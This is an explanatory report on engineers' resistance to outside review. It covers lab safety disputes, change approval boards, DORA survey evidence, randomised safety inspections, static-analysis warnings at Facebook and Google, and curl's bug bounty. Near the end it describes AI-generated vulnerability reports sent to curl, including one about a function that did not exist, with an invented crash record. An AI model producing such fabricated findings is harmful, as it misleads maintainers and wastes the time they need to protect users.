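# Why engineering teams resist external oversight, and what has reduced that resistance

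## What external oversight is and how resistance shows

External oversight of technical work is review by people outside the team who can demand changes, withhold approval or report what they find. Software companies, universities and AI developers use it, and the people under review often resist it. Most of what researchers know about that resistance comes from sociology, psychology and studies of software engineering.

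A dispute over a floor tile at an American university is a fairly ordinary example of resistance to oversight. A professor pried up a cracked tile in his office, found asbestos underneath and called the university's environmental health and safety office. Its staff came, but they and the professor quarreled and he threw them out. The staff decided to seal his office for a week, although he had meetings to hold there. An administrator caught between the two sides had the facilities department do the repair instead. Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, heard this account from the administrator, who was unsure what had started the quarrel.

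In this report, "builders" are the software engineers, laboratory scientists and AI researchers whose work is reviewed, and "reviewers" are anyone outside the building team who checks that work. The professor in this story is a builder, and the safety staff are reviewers. The same university paid both, but the safety office still counts as external oversight because it was outside the professor's group and could close his lab.

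Reviewers differ in how closely they are connected to the team. The closest is a colleague from another team who reads code before it goes into the product. Specialists in the same organization, such as a security group or a laboratory safety office, are less close, followed by committees whose approval the team needs. A change approval board, for instance, sits outside the development team and must approve software changes before release. Hired outsiders are more distant still. Penetration testers, for example, are contracted to attack a product to find ways in. A red team, which may consist of employees or outsiders, looks for failures in a system by acting as an adversary would. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access to internal models, records or staff. Government regulators are the most distant from the team.

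An overseer inside a company can have more power over a team than one outside it. A change approval board can stop a release the same afternoon, while a hired tester can often only file a report. Even a reviewer with the right to publish may have to redact a report, removing information at the reviewed company's request.

### Forms of resistance

Refusal is the easiest form of resistance to observe, because somebody has to say no. The person refusing also needs a fairly secure position. Gray and Silbey thought the professor could normally ignore the safety rules because he did not fear that the people enforcing them could damage his standing.

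Delay can be measured from dated records. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) follows a 37-person software team for a year, starting with a penetration test in which outside consultants spent two months attacking the product. The consultants filed 56 vulnerabilities in the team's issue tracker. A month later they ran a security workshop, and by then the team had fixed 4% of the issues. Eight of the twelve people who answered a questionnaire before the workshop had not looked at the results. In the two months after the workshop, the team fixed about 77%. This could be foot-dragging followed by a change of heart, but the researchers could not tell whether the workshop or the release cycle set the timing, and issue trackers record little about why a ticket waited.

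Withheld information is harder to see because the evidence is something missing. Gray and Silbey describe a 2011 study by Kellogg of two hospitals facing a new 80-hour limit on the working week of surgeons in training. Directors at both hospitals at first avoided tracking the hours because they feared giving regulators proof of violations. An observer can detect this only by knowing which records should exist or by having another source to compare the records with.

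Nominal compliance means meeting the form of a requirement without changing the work. Gray saw it while working on the production line of a Canadian steel plant. He arrived one day to find the oil gone from the floor, the guards back on the machines and everyone in protective equipment. The next day the plant had returned to normal. His colleagues explained that it had been a tour day, and one of them said that management had made him sign sheets confirming safety training he had never had. An inspector who comes only on tour days will not discover this, but someone who is present between tours or visits unannounced can.

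Builders may also substitute their own judgement for a rule or a finding. Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues (2019), in *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company*, recorded two reasons for leaving security flaws unfixed: attackers were unlikely to find bugs that had sat in an application for years, and fixing everything cost too much. A fuller account of the fieldwork, *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model*, traces some vulnerabilities to deliberate choices, and attributes them to the difficulty of managing different stakeholders' responsibilities rather than to a lack of skill. The researchers learned of these decisions, which the code alone would not have shown, by working in the company, testing its software and watching how people reacted to the results.

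The last form of resistance is complaining to managers, who can overrule or bypass the reviewer, as the university administrator did. Outsiders can find evidence of this in emails, exemption requests and reversed decisions, if they have access to them.

Silence is a poor sign of acceptance. A builder who raises no objection may agree, may have found a way round the rule, may not have read the report, or may be afraid. The steelworker who signed the false training sheets kept quiet because he was afraid that if he spoke up, all 450 people at the plant would lose their jobs and he would be blamed. A former team leader at the plant said that summer students who complained about safety got worse jobs and might not get an offer the following year. Punishing someone for raising a concern or helping a reviewer is called retaliation, and where people expect it, an observer can learn very little from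 a lack of complaints.

People's answers about their own behaviour can also be unreliable. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe a Chicago survey in which all 1,575 residents questioned said they had "never" taken inexpensive items from shops without paying. Reviewers' impressions are no more reliable. In *DASP* (2022), a study of how companies adopt security practices, security specialists say that most developers regard security teams as bearers of bad news. But *Less is More* (2022), summarising earlier research, calls the findings on developers' attitudes inconclusive. Several studies found that developers put visible features ahead of security, while another found them more concerned about security than about other kinds of reliability.

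Not every gap between a rule and daily practice is resistance. In Huising and Silbey's (2011) study of laboratory safety, front-line managers kept the work "close to compliant" and treated some remaining gap as normal.

### Builders and their employers

Builders and the organisation that employs them can differ over whether to resist oversight. In Kellogg's hospitals, the first-year residents wanted the 80-hour limit, while senior surgeons and directors objected. The software team that Türpe and colleagues followed is a milder case, because nobody in the company refused a review. Most of the developers who answered the first questionnaire hoped the penetration test would start a lasting improvement in security. Managers wanted to get the "number down", meaning the count of open issues, and gave no extra time for anything beyond that. One developer said of security initiatives that "if we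 did not do it, nobody would notice".

After an inspection by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the university agreed to create a management system for laboratory hazards. Professors called the rules nonsense and passed the paperwork to their students.

The distinction affects which remedies will work. Training engineers to value security will achieve little if their managers give them no time for it, and an order from senior leaders may achieve equally little among scientists who can ignore it without consequences.

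### Deterrence and legitimacy

Research on compliance offers two main explanations of why people follow rules. One is deterrence theory, in which people weigh the expected penalty against the gain from breaking a rule. Suppose that skipping a rule saves a builder an amount *g*, that a reviewer catches the violation with probability *p*, and that the penalty is *F*. The builder complies when *p* × *F* is greater than *g*. This fits the steel plant well, since the chance of detection was high on tour days and close to zero on other days, and the machine guards were on only for the tours. It also fits the tenured professor, for whom *F* was small. Such compliance lasts only as long as someone is watching. Tyler and Mentovich add that threats and incentives can crowd out people's existing willingness to comply, so that surveillance makes more surveillance necessary.

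The other explanation is legitimacy, the builders' belief that a reviewer or rule has a right to their obedience, apart from any penalty. Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale, argues that authorities earn it largely through procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how they make decisions and treat people. It has four components:

- voice, a chance to be heard before the decision;
- neutrality, meaning consistent rules and decisions based on facts;
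- respect, meaning polite treatment and regard for people's rights;
- trust in the motives of whoever decides.

On this theory, developers should be more willing to cooperate with a security reviewer, even on unwelcome findings, if the reviewer hears them out before filing a finding, applies the same severity scale to every team, stays civil, and seems to want a safer product rather than a longer list of problems.

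Much of the evidence concerns police and courts, and it is stronger on attitudes than on conduct. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* updates a 2017 review by Nagin and Telep and reaches much the same conclusion, that researchers have not established that fairer treatment by police makes people obey the law more. Some experiments are encouraging. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programmes, describes a randomised trial of a fair-treatment checklist for officers questioning terrorism suspects at ports. People whose interviewers used the checklist felt more obliged to obey the law and more willing to cooperate, though both results are self-reported.

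A trial in Vietnam comes closer to industrial oversight. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, gave firms the chance to comment on draft regulations. According to J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, the firms that took part complied better afterwards, while firms that received only information about the rules did not. This is some evidence for giving people a say in the rules they must follow, although a firm's dealings with a ministry are quite different from an engineer's dealings with an auditor.

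Tyler's theory also has a limit that matters for outside reviewers. Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment in which an experimenter wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater treated Berkeley students disrespectfully. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter wore the Berkeley sweater. If people care most about fair treatment from their own group, an outside reviewer may gain less from being courteous than a colleague would.

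### Threat, obstacle or ally

People in different positions in one organisation can see the same reviewer quite differently. Gray and Silbey pooled interviews and field notes from the steel plant, from 158 truck drivers and from university laboratories, where the fieldwork lasted six years. Some people saw regulators as a threat to their jobs or their employer. Others saw them as obstacles, officials who did not understand the work, and a third group treated them as allies who were knowledgeable and worth consulting. A person's view seemed to depend on their expertise, their autonomy and how often they dealt with regulators.

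| Position | Expertise | Autonomy | Contact with regulators | Usual view of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory production workers | Low | Low | Low | Threat |
| Laboratory technicians | Low to high | Low | Low | Threat |
| Graduate students | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Any of the three |
| Professors | High | High | Low | Obstacle |
| University lawyers | Low to high | High | Low | Threat or obstacle |
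| University safety officers | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Ally |

The clearest comparison is between people who dealt with the same EPA lawyers over the same agreement. The university's attorney rarely spoke to the lawyers outside the formal reports and assumed they would interpret every document against him. One of the lawyers asked, "Am I the enemy?" The university's compliance managers, however, met them far more often than the required twice a year, asked their advice and traded stories about arrogant professors.

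The study cannot show that contact turns opponents into allies, because the managers sought the extra meetings themselves. Their friendly view may have led to the contact as much as resulted from it. Attorneys also have professional reasons for suspicion that safety managers lack. Gray and Silbey did not choose their sites at random, and they offer the link between these views and actual compliance as a hypothesis. They also warn that close relations can slide into regulatory capture, where the regulator serves those it should control. Huising later called the benign version relational authority, a reviewer's capacity to win voluntary compliance through regular dealings with builders.

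### When resistance is justified

Some resistance is justified. Review takes builders' time, delays work and can create new hazards, so it is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Before the twice-yearly inspections at the university, laboratory workers cleaned up so frantically that they occasionally poured reactive chemicals into a single container, producing noxious fumes and sometimes a small explosion. Truck drivers had a similar complaint about the legal limit on their hours. One driver from Texas ran out of permitted time at a Philadelphia port, had to stay there overnight amid sirens and gunshots, and got no rest before the next shift.

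Builders also have reason to object to a false alarm, a reported problem that is not real or that the builder sees no reason to fix. However, the builder may misjudge whether a problem needs fixing. The scientists who told Gray and Silbey that factory rules could never suit a laboratory often had little or no face-to-face contact with regulators. They also believed that industrial work was repetitive and easy to script, which studies of industrial safety contradict. There was asbestos under the professor's floor, although he may have been right that a week's closure was excessive.

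### Cooperation and problems fixed

Builders' cooperation with oversight should be measured separately from the oversight's effectiveness. Cooperation shows in how much access builders give reviewers, how fully they answer questions, and what they do when nobody is checking. Effectiveness shows in how many real problems reviewers find and what share of them builders fix.

The software team did well on both counts, up to a point. Its members enjoyed the workshop and resolved almost all of the 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of which the consultants had rated critical. Yet when Türpe and colleagues interviewed 14 of them six to ten months later, they could not identify any specific change in how they worked, and none could name a person responsible for the product's security. A penetration test finds only some of a product's flaws, so the team's fixes did not show how many flaws remained or how many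 the team would later introduce. At the university, cooperation failed. The safety staff would not come back and the professor would not move his furniture, but the facilities department still repaired the floor within a few hours on the second day.

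## The delay and cost of outside approval

A change approval board delays builders even when it approves everything they submit, because each change has to wait for the board to meet. A builder whose change was sound gets little in return for the wait. Companies can measure the delay, because they usually know when a change was ready and when it went live, but its benefit is harder to establish.

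### How a board works

Universities publish their boards' timetables, so the process is easy to follow there. At Washington University in St. Louis, WashU IT has a board that meets every Wednesday at 10 a.m. A change goes through five steps at a board of this kind:

1. Submission: the builder files a request that sets out the steps of the change, the expected downtime, the customers affected, the tests and a way to reverse the change if it fails.
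2. Queue: the request waits for the next meeting.
3. Meeting: the members go through the requests, looking for risks and for clashes with other teams' work.
4. Decision: the board approves the request, refuses it or sends it back. A builder who has to revise a request may miss another meeting.
5. Release: an approved change waits for its slot in the calendar.

At WashU, the board must see a change no later than its meeting the week before the release. If a builder finishes a change on a Wednesday afternoon, just after the board has met, the board sees it the following Wednesday and it can go live the Monday after that, twelve days after it was ready. A change finished just in time for the Wednesday meeting still waits five days.

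Other boards delay changes at different points. SUNY Fredonia's *Infrastructure Security Office (ISO) Change Management Process* requires 3, 5 or 11 days' notice depending on risk, and sends high-risk changes through two boards. The University of Illinois' *Technology Services, Change Management Documentation* holds late requests until the following week unless the builder persuades the board to look at them sooner. Emergency changes there need only the service owner's approval, which gives builders a reason to call a change an emergency.

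The paperwork takes time too. A manager at the bank Morgan Stanley said an engineer there had counted 81 steps to create and approve the documents for a single line of code. This is probably not a typical case, because it comes from Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, which the head of a company that sells tools for tracking software changes co-wrote.

### Evidence from surveys of software teams

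The best-known evidence against boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. DevOps is the practice of joining the work of writing software to the work of running it. Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, used more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations, which they gathered over four years. They measured a team's delivery of software in four ways:

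- lead time, from when a builder commits code to when it is running for users;
- deployment frequency, or how often the team releases;
- restore time, or how long the team takes to recover from a failure;
- change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a problem and need a repair.

Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board had longer lead times, released less often and took longer to recover. Outside approval was not correlated with the change failure rate. Team Topologies quotes the three researchers' conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

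DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) added figures from almost 1,000 new respondents. Those whose organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, meaning teams that typically release between once a month and once every six months. But only 12% of all teams were low performers, so most teams with formal approval must have been outside that group.

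Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, which releases several times a day. DORA concludes that organisations should explain their existing process better. This would be easy to do, but DORA measured clarity together with whether the process was lightweight, so explaining a slow process may help less than this result suggests.

Part of the link between boards and poor performance follows from how performance is measured, since two of the four measures are about speed and a team whose board meets weekly cannot release several times a day. But a weekly meeting does not explain lead times of several months, so teams with boards probably differ from other teams in other ways too. DORA found that companies with more than 5,000 employees did worse, and suggested heavy approval processes and tightly coupled systems as reasons. In a tightly coupled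 system, a change to one part can break others, which slows releases with or without a board.

Poor performance may also lead organisations to add approval boards. DORA says that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, and argues that this makes matters worse. But if troubled organisations are more likely to add boards, boards would be associated with poor performance even if they had no effect. Respondents to each survey report their approval process and their performance at the same time, so the surveys cannot show which came first.

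The answers are also the respondents' own estimates. DORA recruited them through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it probably reached many people who already favoured DevOps. Martin Fowler, a software consultant, wrote in his foreword to Forsgren and colleagues' book that he found the analysis convincing, but he warned that surveys capture subjective perceptions and that he might be too ready to believe conclusions he already advocated. *A review of Accelerate*, by a software engineer, doubts that the book scientifically validated its practices but finds most of its advice fine.

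The result on failures matters most, because a board's main purpose is to prevent them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, an earlier survey in the same programme with over 9,200 responses, found that boards greatly reduced speed and had a negligible effect on failed changes. Unlike the later book, it found no effect on restore times. However, the change failure rate in the 2014 data did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing, so the measure may be too crude to detect a benefit from boards.

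### Boards that approve nearly everything

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used firms' own records for its report *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), which analysed about a million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer (2021), about 1.6% of changes caused an incident, and major changes were twice as likely to do so as standard ones. Firms' review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards did not reject a single change all year.

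The FCA questioned whether boards were an effective check. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes a tendency towards rubber-stamping. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports the FCA's milder explanation that boards may work as "flight control", coordinating changes more than judging them.

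A high approval rate is hard to interpret because a board that approves almost everything could still be preventing failures. Builders who expect the board to question them may test more carefully, write a better plan for reversing the change, or drop a weak proposal before anyone else sees it.

The FCA's figures also make a high approval rate less surprising. If 1.6% of all changes cause incidents and major changes are twice as risky as standard ones, perhaps 3% of major changes do. A board that could foresee every incident would still approve about 97% of major changes. If it rejected one in ten, it would stop more than two sound changes for each bad one. A board that never rejects anything is harder to defend, although it may send weak requests back for more work, which a count of rejections would miss.

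It would be more useful to know how many requests builders withdrew or rewrote, and how often similar changes failed with and without a board's approval. The FCA found that emergency changes, which often skip the usual checks, were less likely to cause incidents, but this is weak evidence against review because, as the FCA suggested, people making an emergency change may be more alert to the risk. Firms that released frequently had fewer incidents from changes, and so did firms whose arrangements for governing changes were more than a year old. These are correlations too, but they do not suggest that a bank should give up oversight to release faster.

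### The price of one prevented failure

Suppose, using invented numbers, that builders finish 40 changes a week, spread evenly over the seven days, and that a board meets once a week. Each change waits 3.5 days on average, so the board adds 40 × 3.5 = 140 change-days of delay a week, where a change-day is one finished change waiting for one day. A board that prevents one failure a week is worth the delay only if that failure would have done more harm than the 140 change-days do.

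That delay may be worthwhile if it prevents a failure that would have stopped a bank's customers from making payments, but not if it only prevents a misplaced button. Delaying a change by a day also wastes less than a day of work, because engineers can do something else while they wait. Users still have to wait for the improvement, which may itself fix a fault.

Now suppose that only the riskiest 10% of changes go to the board. Four changes wait 3.5 days each, for a total of 14 change-days. The board prevents the failure only if the change that would cause it is among those four. If the chance of that is *q*, the average delay per prevented failure is 14 ÷ *q* change-days.

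| Changes sent to the board | Chance that the failure is among them | Change-days per week | Change-days per prevented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 100% | 140 | 140 |
| Riskiest 4 | 100% | 14 | 14 |
| Riskiest 4 | 50% | 14 | 28 |
| 4 at random | 10% | 14 | 140 |

How well this works depends on how well the firm can predict which changes are risky. If it picks no better than chance, each prevented failure requires as much delay as before, and nine out of ten failures get through. If it picks out 50% of the risky changes, it has a failure every other week that the full board would have stopped. Sending the other 36 changes to the board would prevent those failures too, but would add 252 change-days of delay for each one. A firm whose failures are very expensive might reasonably accept that delay.

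A shorter list also gives the board more time for each change. In a one-hour meeting, 40 changes get 90 seconds each, while four get 15 minutes. The queue can also create risk if builders respond by releasing less often and in larger batches. DORA's survey supported the idea that this leads to more failures.

### Review within the team

DORA recommends moving most approval into the team, arguing that people far from the code may not understand what a change will do. A colleague reviews each change before it joins the shared code, and automated tests and code analysis run on every change. Automated limits can also block a change that a colleague has approved, for example if it would raise computing costs too far. High-risk changes get additional scrutiny. The board still coordinates teams and advises on decisions that trade speed against business risk.

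Many regulated organisations cannot abolish approval because separation-of-duties rules require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that nobody controls it from start to finish. DORA gives the payment card industry's security standard and the US government's risk management framework as examples. It argues that review by a colleague can meet such a rule if the team's software records who wrote and who approved each change, so that an auditor can check the whole history.

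A review that meets the rule may still be a weak check, because a teammate has the same manager and deadline as the author, and colleagues who review each other's work every day have reasons to be lenient. Peer review reduces engineers' resistance partly by removing the outsider, so its success does not show that they would accept external oversight if it were faster.

Risk-tiered approval requires an outsider's approval for only some changes. Brigham Young University's *Change Toolkit* lets low-risk changes go ahead with a manager's approval on two business days' notice, while medium-risk changes go to the board. The University of Texas at Austin allows builders to propose a routine change as a "standard change" once it has succeeded three times in a row. This seems sensible because builders can earn lighter review through a good record. The weak point of any tiered system is the rating,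 since builders who rate their own changes have a reason to rate them low.

There is little direct evidence that tiers work. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of unsigned notes on *Accelerate*, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process did better. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found more effective change management at firms with automated testing and less rigid approval, but this was another survey, and Puppet sells automation software. Tiers save waiting time because fewer changes need approval, but nobody has shown that the failure rate stays as low.

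### Approval when AI writes the code

AI tools make this problem more urgent, because builders can produce changes faster than their colleagues can read them. The evidence so far is mostly one disputed episode at Amazon in March 2026. After a series of outages, an internal briefing mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with generative AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, says Amazon then required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

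Neither account gives failure rates or waiting times, so the episode cannot show whether senior sign-off would help. Sign-off would create a queue if AI multiplied the number of changes while the number of senior engineers stayed the same. AI also makes separation of duties less clear, because when an engineer asks an AI tool for code and then approves it, the record may show an author and a separate approver although only one person has looked at the change.

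### Whether inspection costs what firms fear

Firms choose their own approval processes, so the software studies cannot separate the effect of an approval board from the kind of firm that has one. Workplace safety inspections allow a better comparison because California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen.

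Levine (2012) explained the method and results in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The researchers matched each inspected firm with one from the same industry and region. They used workers' compensation claims to count injuries because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause more injuries.

Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The lower injury rate seemed to last at least five years. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over that time, though most of the estimated savings come from executives' estimates of indirect costs such as lost production.

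The researchers found no sign of the economic damage that critics of inspection had predicted:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

None of these effects was statistically significant. The interval for employment makes a substantial loss of jobs unlikely, but the one for sales includes a fall of 8%. About 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had gone out of business by 2006, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

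The US Department of Labor's review rated the study's causal evidence as only moderate, although Levine had described the design as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they had to construct the comparison group themselves, and inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The rating seems fair, although the two groups had similar trends before the inspections, which makes a real effect more likely.

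This is good evidence against the fear that outside inspection must harm a business, at least for firms like these, which had a single site and an average of 34 employees. It is weaker evidence about approval boards, because work at a factory can mostly continue during an inspection, whereas a board holds up every change it reviews. Software reviewers could copy the inspectors by checking a random sample of changes after release. Engineers would not have to wait, but users might find faults before the reviewers did.

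## False alarms and late findings

Reviewing changes after release means engineers don't have to wait for approval, but the findings reach them after they have moved on to other work. Engineers tend not to act on late findings, and they stop reading even prompt ones if too many are wrong. Much of the evidence comes from static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in source code without running it. At large companies, a separate team often chooses and runs these tools, so their warnings are a form of outside review.

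### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes, of which 10 contain a real defect. A tool catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 changes, or about 50. The engineers get roughly 58 warnings, of which only about 14% are right. False alarms outnumber the defects caught because so many more changes are sound than defective. If the tool wrongly flags only 0.5% of the sound changes, it raises about 5 false alarms, and about 62% of its warnings are right.

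In general, if a share *d* of changes are defective, and the tool flags a share *c* of the defective changes and a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of warnings that are right is

*p* = *dc* ÷ (*dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

If a fraction *p* of warnings identify real defects, a builder who spends *m* minutes checking each warning spends an average of *m* ÷ *p* minutes per real defect. At ten minutes a warning, that is about 72 minutes with the first tool and 16 with the second. Late warnings take longer to check because the builder has to remember how the code works before judging them. If each takes 30 minutes, the first tool requires more than three and a half hours of checking per real defect, so ignoring it can seem sensible.

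Developers also complain about correct warnings. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company and the rest graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought static analysis tools were worth using, but 14 complained about the output, including false alarms, the number of warnings and poor presentation. One described a long list of warnings as "a bunch of junk to sift through".

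Even more of the developers, 19, said the tools did not explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do about it. Fifteen had trouble fitting the tools into their work, for example because they had to leave their editor to see the results. The sample was small and included only people who had used such tools. The interviews are better evidence of what annoys developers than of how many warnings they ignore.

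### The same findings, delivered earlier

Facebook's Infer tool looks for errors such as crashes and memory problems in the company's apps. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first ran it every night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

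The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review by a colleague. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues. The analysis and its error rate were the same, so a fall in false alarms cannot explain the improvement. But Facebook had changed more than the timing:

| | Overnight list | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Code examined | The whole Android app | One change |
| Issues shown | Old and new | By default, only new ones |
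| Recipient | A developer the Infer team picked | The author of the change |
| Delivery | After a nightly run | Within about 15 to 20 minutes |
| Issues fixed | Almost none | Over 70% |

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A report about code they weren't working on forced them to drop their current problem, whereas during code review they were already thinking about the change. The right person to fix an issue in existing code can also be hard to find, since whoever caused it may have left the company. A comment on a new change goes to its author, so it is probably relevant to the person who receives it.

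The older issues may also have mattered less. In a Google survey, developers called 74% of the issues reported when they compiled their code "real problems", but only 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, explain that testing and code review have usually caught the serious errors by then. Some of Facebook's improvement could therefore have come from showing developers defects that mattered more. To isolate the effect of timing, Facebook would have had to show developers some warnings about their new code immediately and hold others back for a week.

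Engineers also have to weigh late warnings against all their other tasks. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in the system that delivers warnings after a change is merged into the shared code. An important warning could get lost among them, and an engineer could spend hours on one that turned out to be noise. The penetration testers in Türpe and colleagues' study may have had the same problem, since their findings also waited in an issue tracker.

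### Google's limit on false alarms

Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java code, and failed each time. In 2006 it put the results of nightly runs on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. It then filed bug reports, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the others were real bugs but not important enough to fix.

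The third attempt put the warnings into code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. It failed too, partly because false alarms made users lose confidence in the tool. Some results also arrived late, and the system sometimes labelled old issues as new. Delivering warnings early probably helps only if they are also worth reading.

Google's next system, Tricorder, runs many checks, most of them written by teams around the company, and posts the results as comments in code review. Google counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if the developer does not act on it. This includes a correct warning that a developer ignores because the message was confusing, but not a mistaken warning that leads a developer to improve the code.

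A check shown in code review must produce less than 10% effective false positives. Sadowski, lead author on the 2018 article, chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it matches the limit at some other companies. In the example above, a tool that catches 8 of the 10 defects would exceed the limit if it wrongly flagged even one of the 990 sound changes.

Google enforces the limit with a button marked "Not useful" next to each finding. Clicking it lets the developer file a bug report with the team that owns the check. Reviewers can also click "Please fix", and authors can click "Apply fix" to accept a suggested correction. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder* (2015), define a check's not-useful rate as

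"Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks).

At 10%, Google puts the check on probation and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may switch the check off immediately, although it usually works with the author to fix it. By contrast, oversight usually requires builders to answer every finding, and nobody counts how many findings wasted their time.

Complaints about supposed false alarms often lead to better explanations. One check warned developers when they passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody reported the warning as wrong, but it was always right, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developer had used another. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain this.

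In 2014 the overall not-useful rate was typically around 5%. This rate understates false alarms as Google defines them, because it leaves out findings that developers ignored without clicking anything. Google also could not measure how many findings developers saw. The rate is evidence that developers rarely found the warnings annoying, but it is weaker evidence that 95% of the warnings were useful.

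Some evidence suggests that Tricorder reduced the problems it detects. After Google began showing the results of one check for redundant code, violations of that check in its codebase fell sharply, and violations of several other checks fell or stopped rising. These declines do not measure how many failures users were spared, since many of the checks concern style or readability.

Google allows no false alarms from checks that stop code from compiling. Before switching on such a check, the team responsible prepares corrections for every existing violation and sends them to the code's owners for approval. In a survey of developers who received these corrections, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively.

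### Bug reports from strangers

Google can switch off a bad check, but a software project that invites reports from the public has much less control over what it receives. Many projects offer bug bounties, which are rewards for privately telling the developers about a security flaw. The developers review each report, decide how serious the flaw is, and pay if they accept the report.

An outsider can also set a disclosure deadline, a date for publishing the flaw whether or not the builders have fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A deadline gives the builders a reason to act on a report, but it can also expose users to attack if the builders are working on a fix and can't finish it in time.

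curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations and a small group of maintainers, the people who look after its code. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explains how they handle reports. Daniel Stenberg is curl's lead developer, and a CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. A reporter writes to the security team through HackerOne, a website for such reports, and usually gets a first response within an hour. The team, which then had seven members, decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing at all. If it is a vulnerability, they agree on its severity with the reporter and write a fix.

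At that time the team received three or four reports a week, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities. Generative AI greatly reduced the work of writing false ones. A report is worth submitting for money if the reward multiplied by the chance of acceptance exceeds the cost of writing it. As a hypothetical example, a 1% chance of $1,000 is worth $10, which would not pay for a day of research but easily pays for a minute with a chatbot. The reporter also loses nothing when maintainers spend hours finding out that the claim is false. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one report about a function that did not exist, with an invented record of the crash.

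curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. Stenberg told the Swedish electronics news site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". The project's notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. curl also stopped using HackerOne, but soon decided that this had been a mistake. It returned on March 1, still without rewards, as Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026).

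### When the AI reports improved

The reports then became more frequent, but also much better. In May, Stenberg said curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the quality was higher than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of an earlier post by Stenberg, puts the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities at about 15 to 16%. It adds that maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same trend in a social media poll.

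By October Stenberg had changed his mind about AI reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026) he wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate, though far too long. He told readers who wanted him to ignore AI reports that this would betray curl's users.

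The invented reports disappeared in the months after the bounty ended, but it is hard to say how much ending it contributed, because AI models were improving at the same time. People also kept sending reports without any prospect of payment, so the bounty was clearly not the only reason people wrote to curl.

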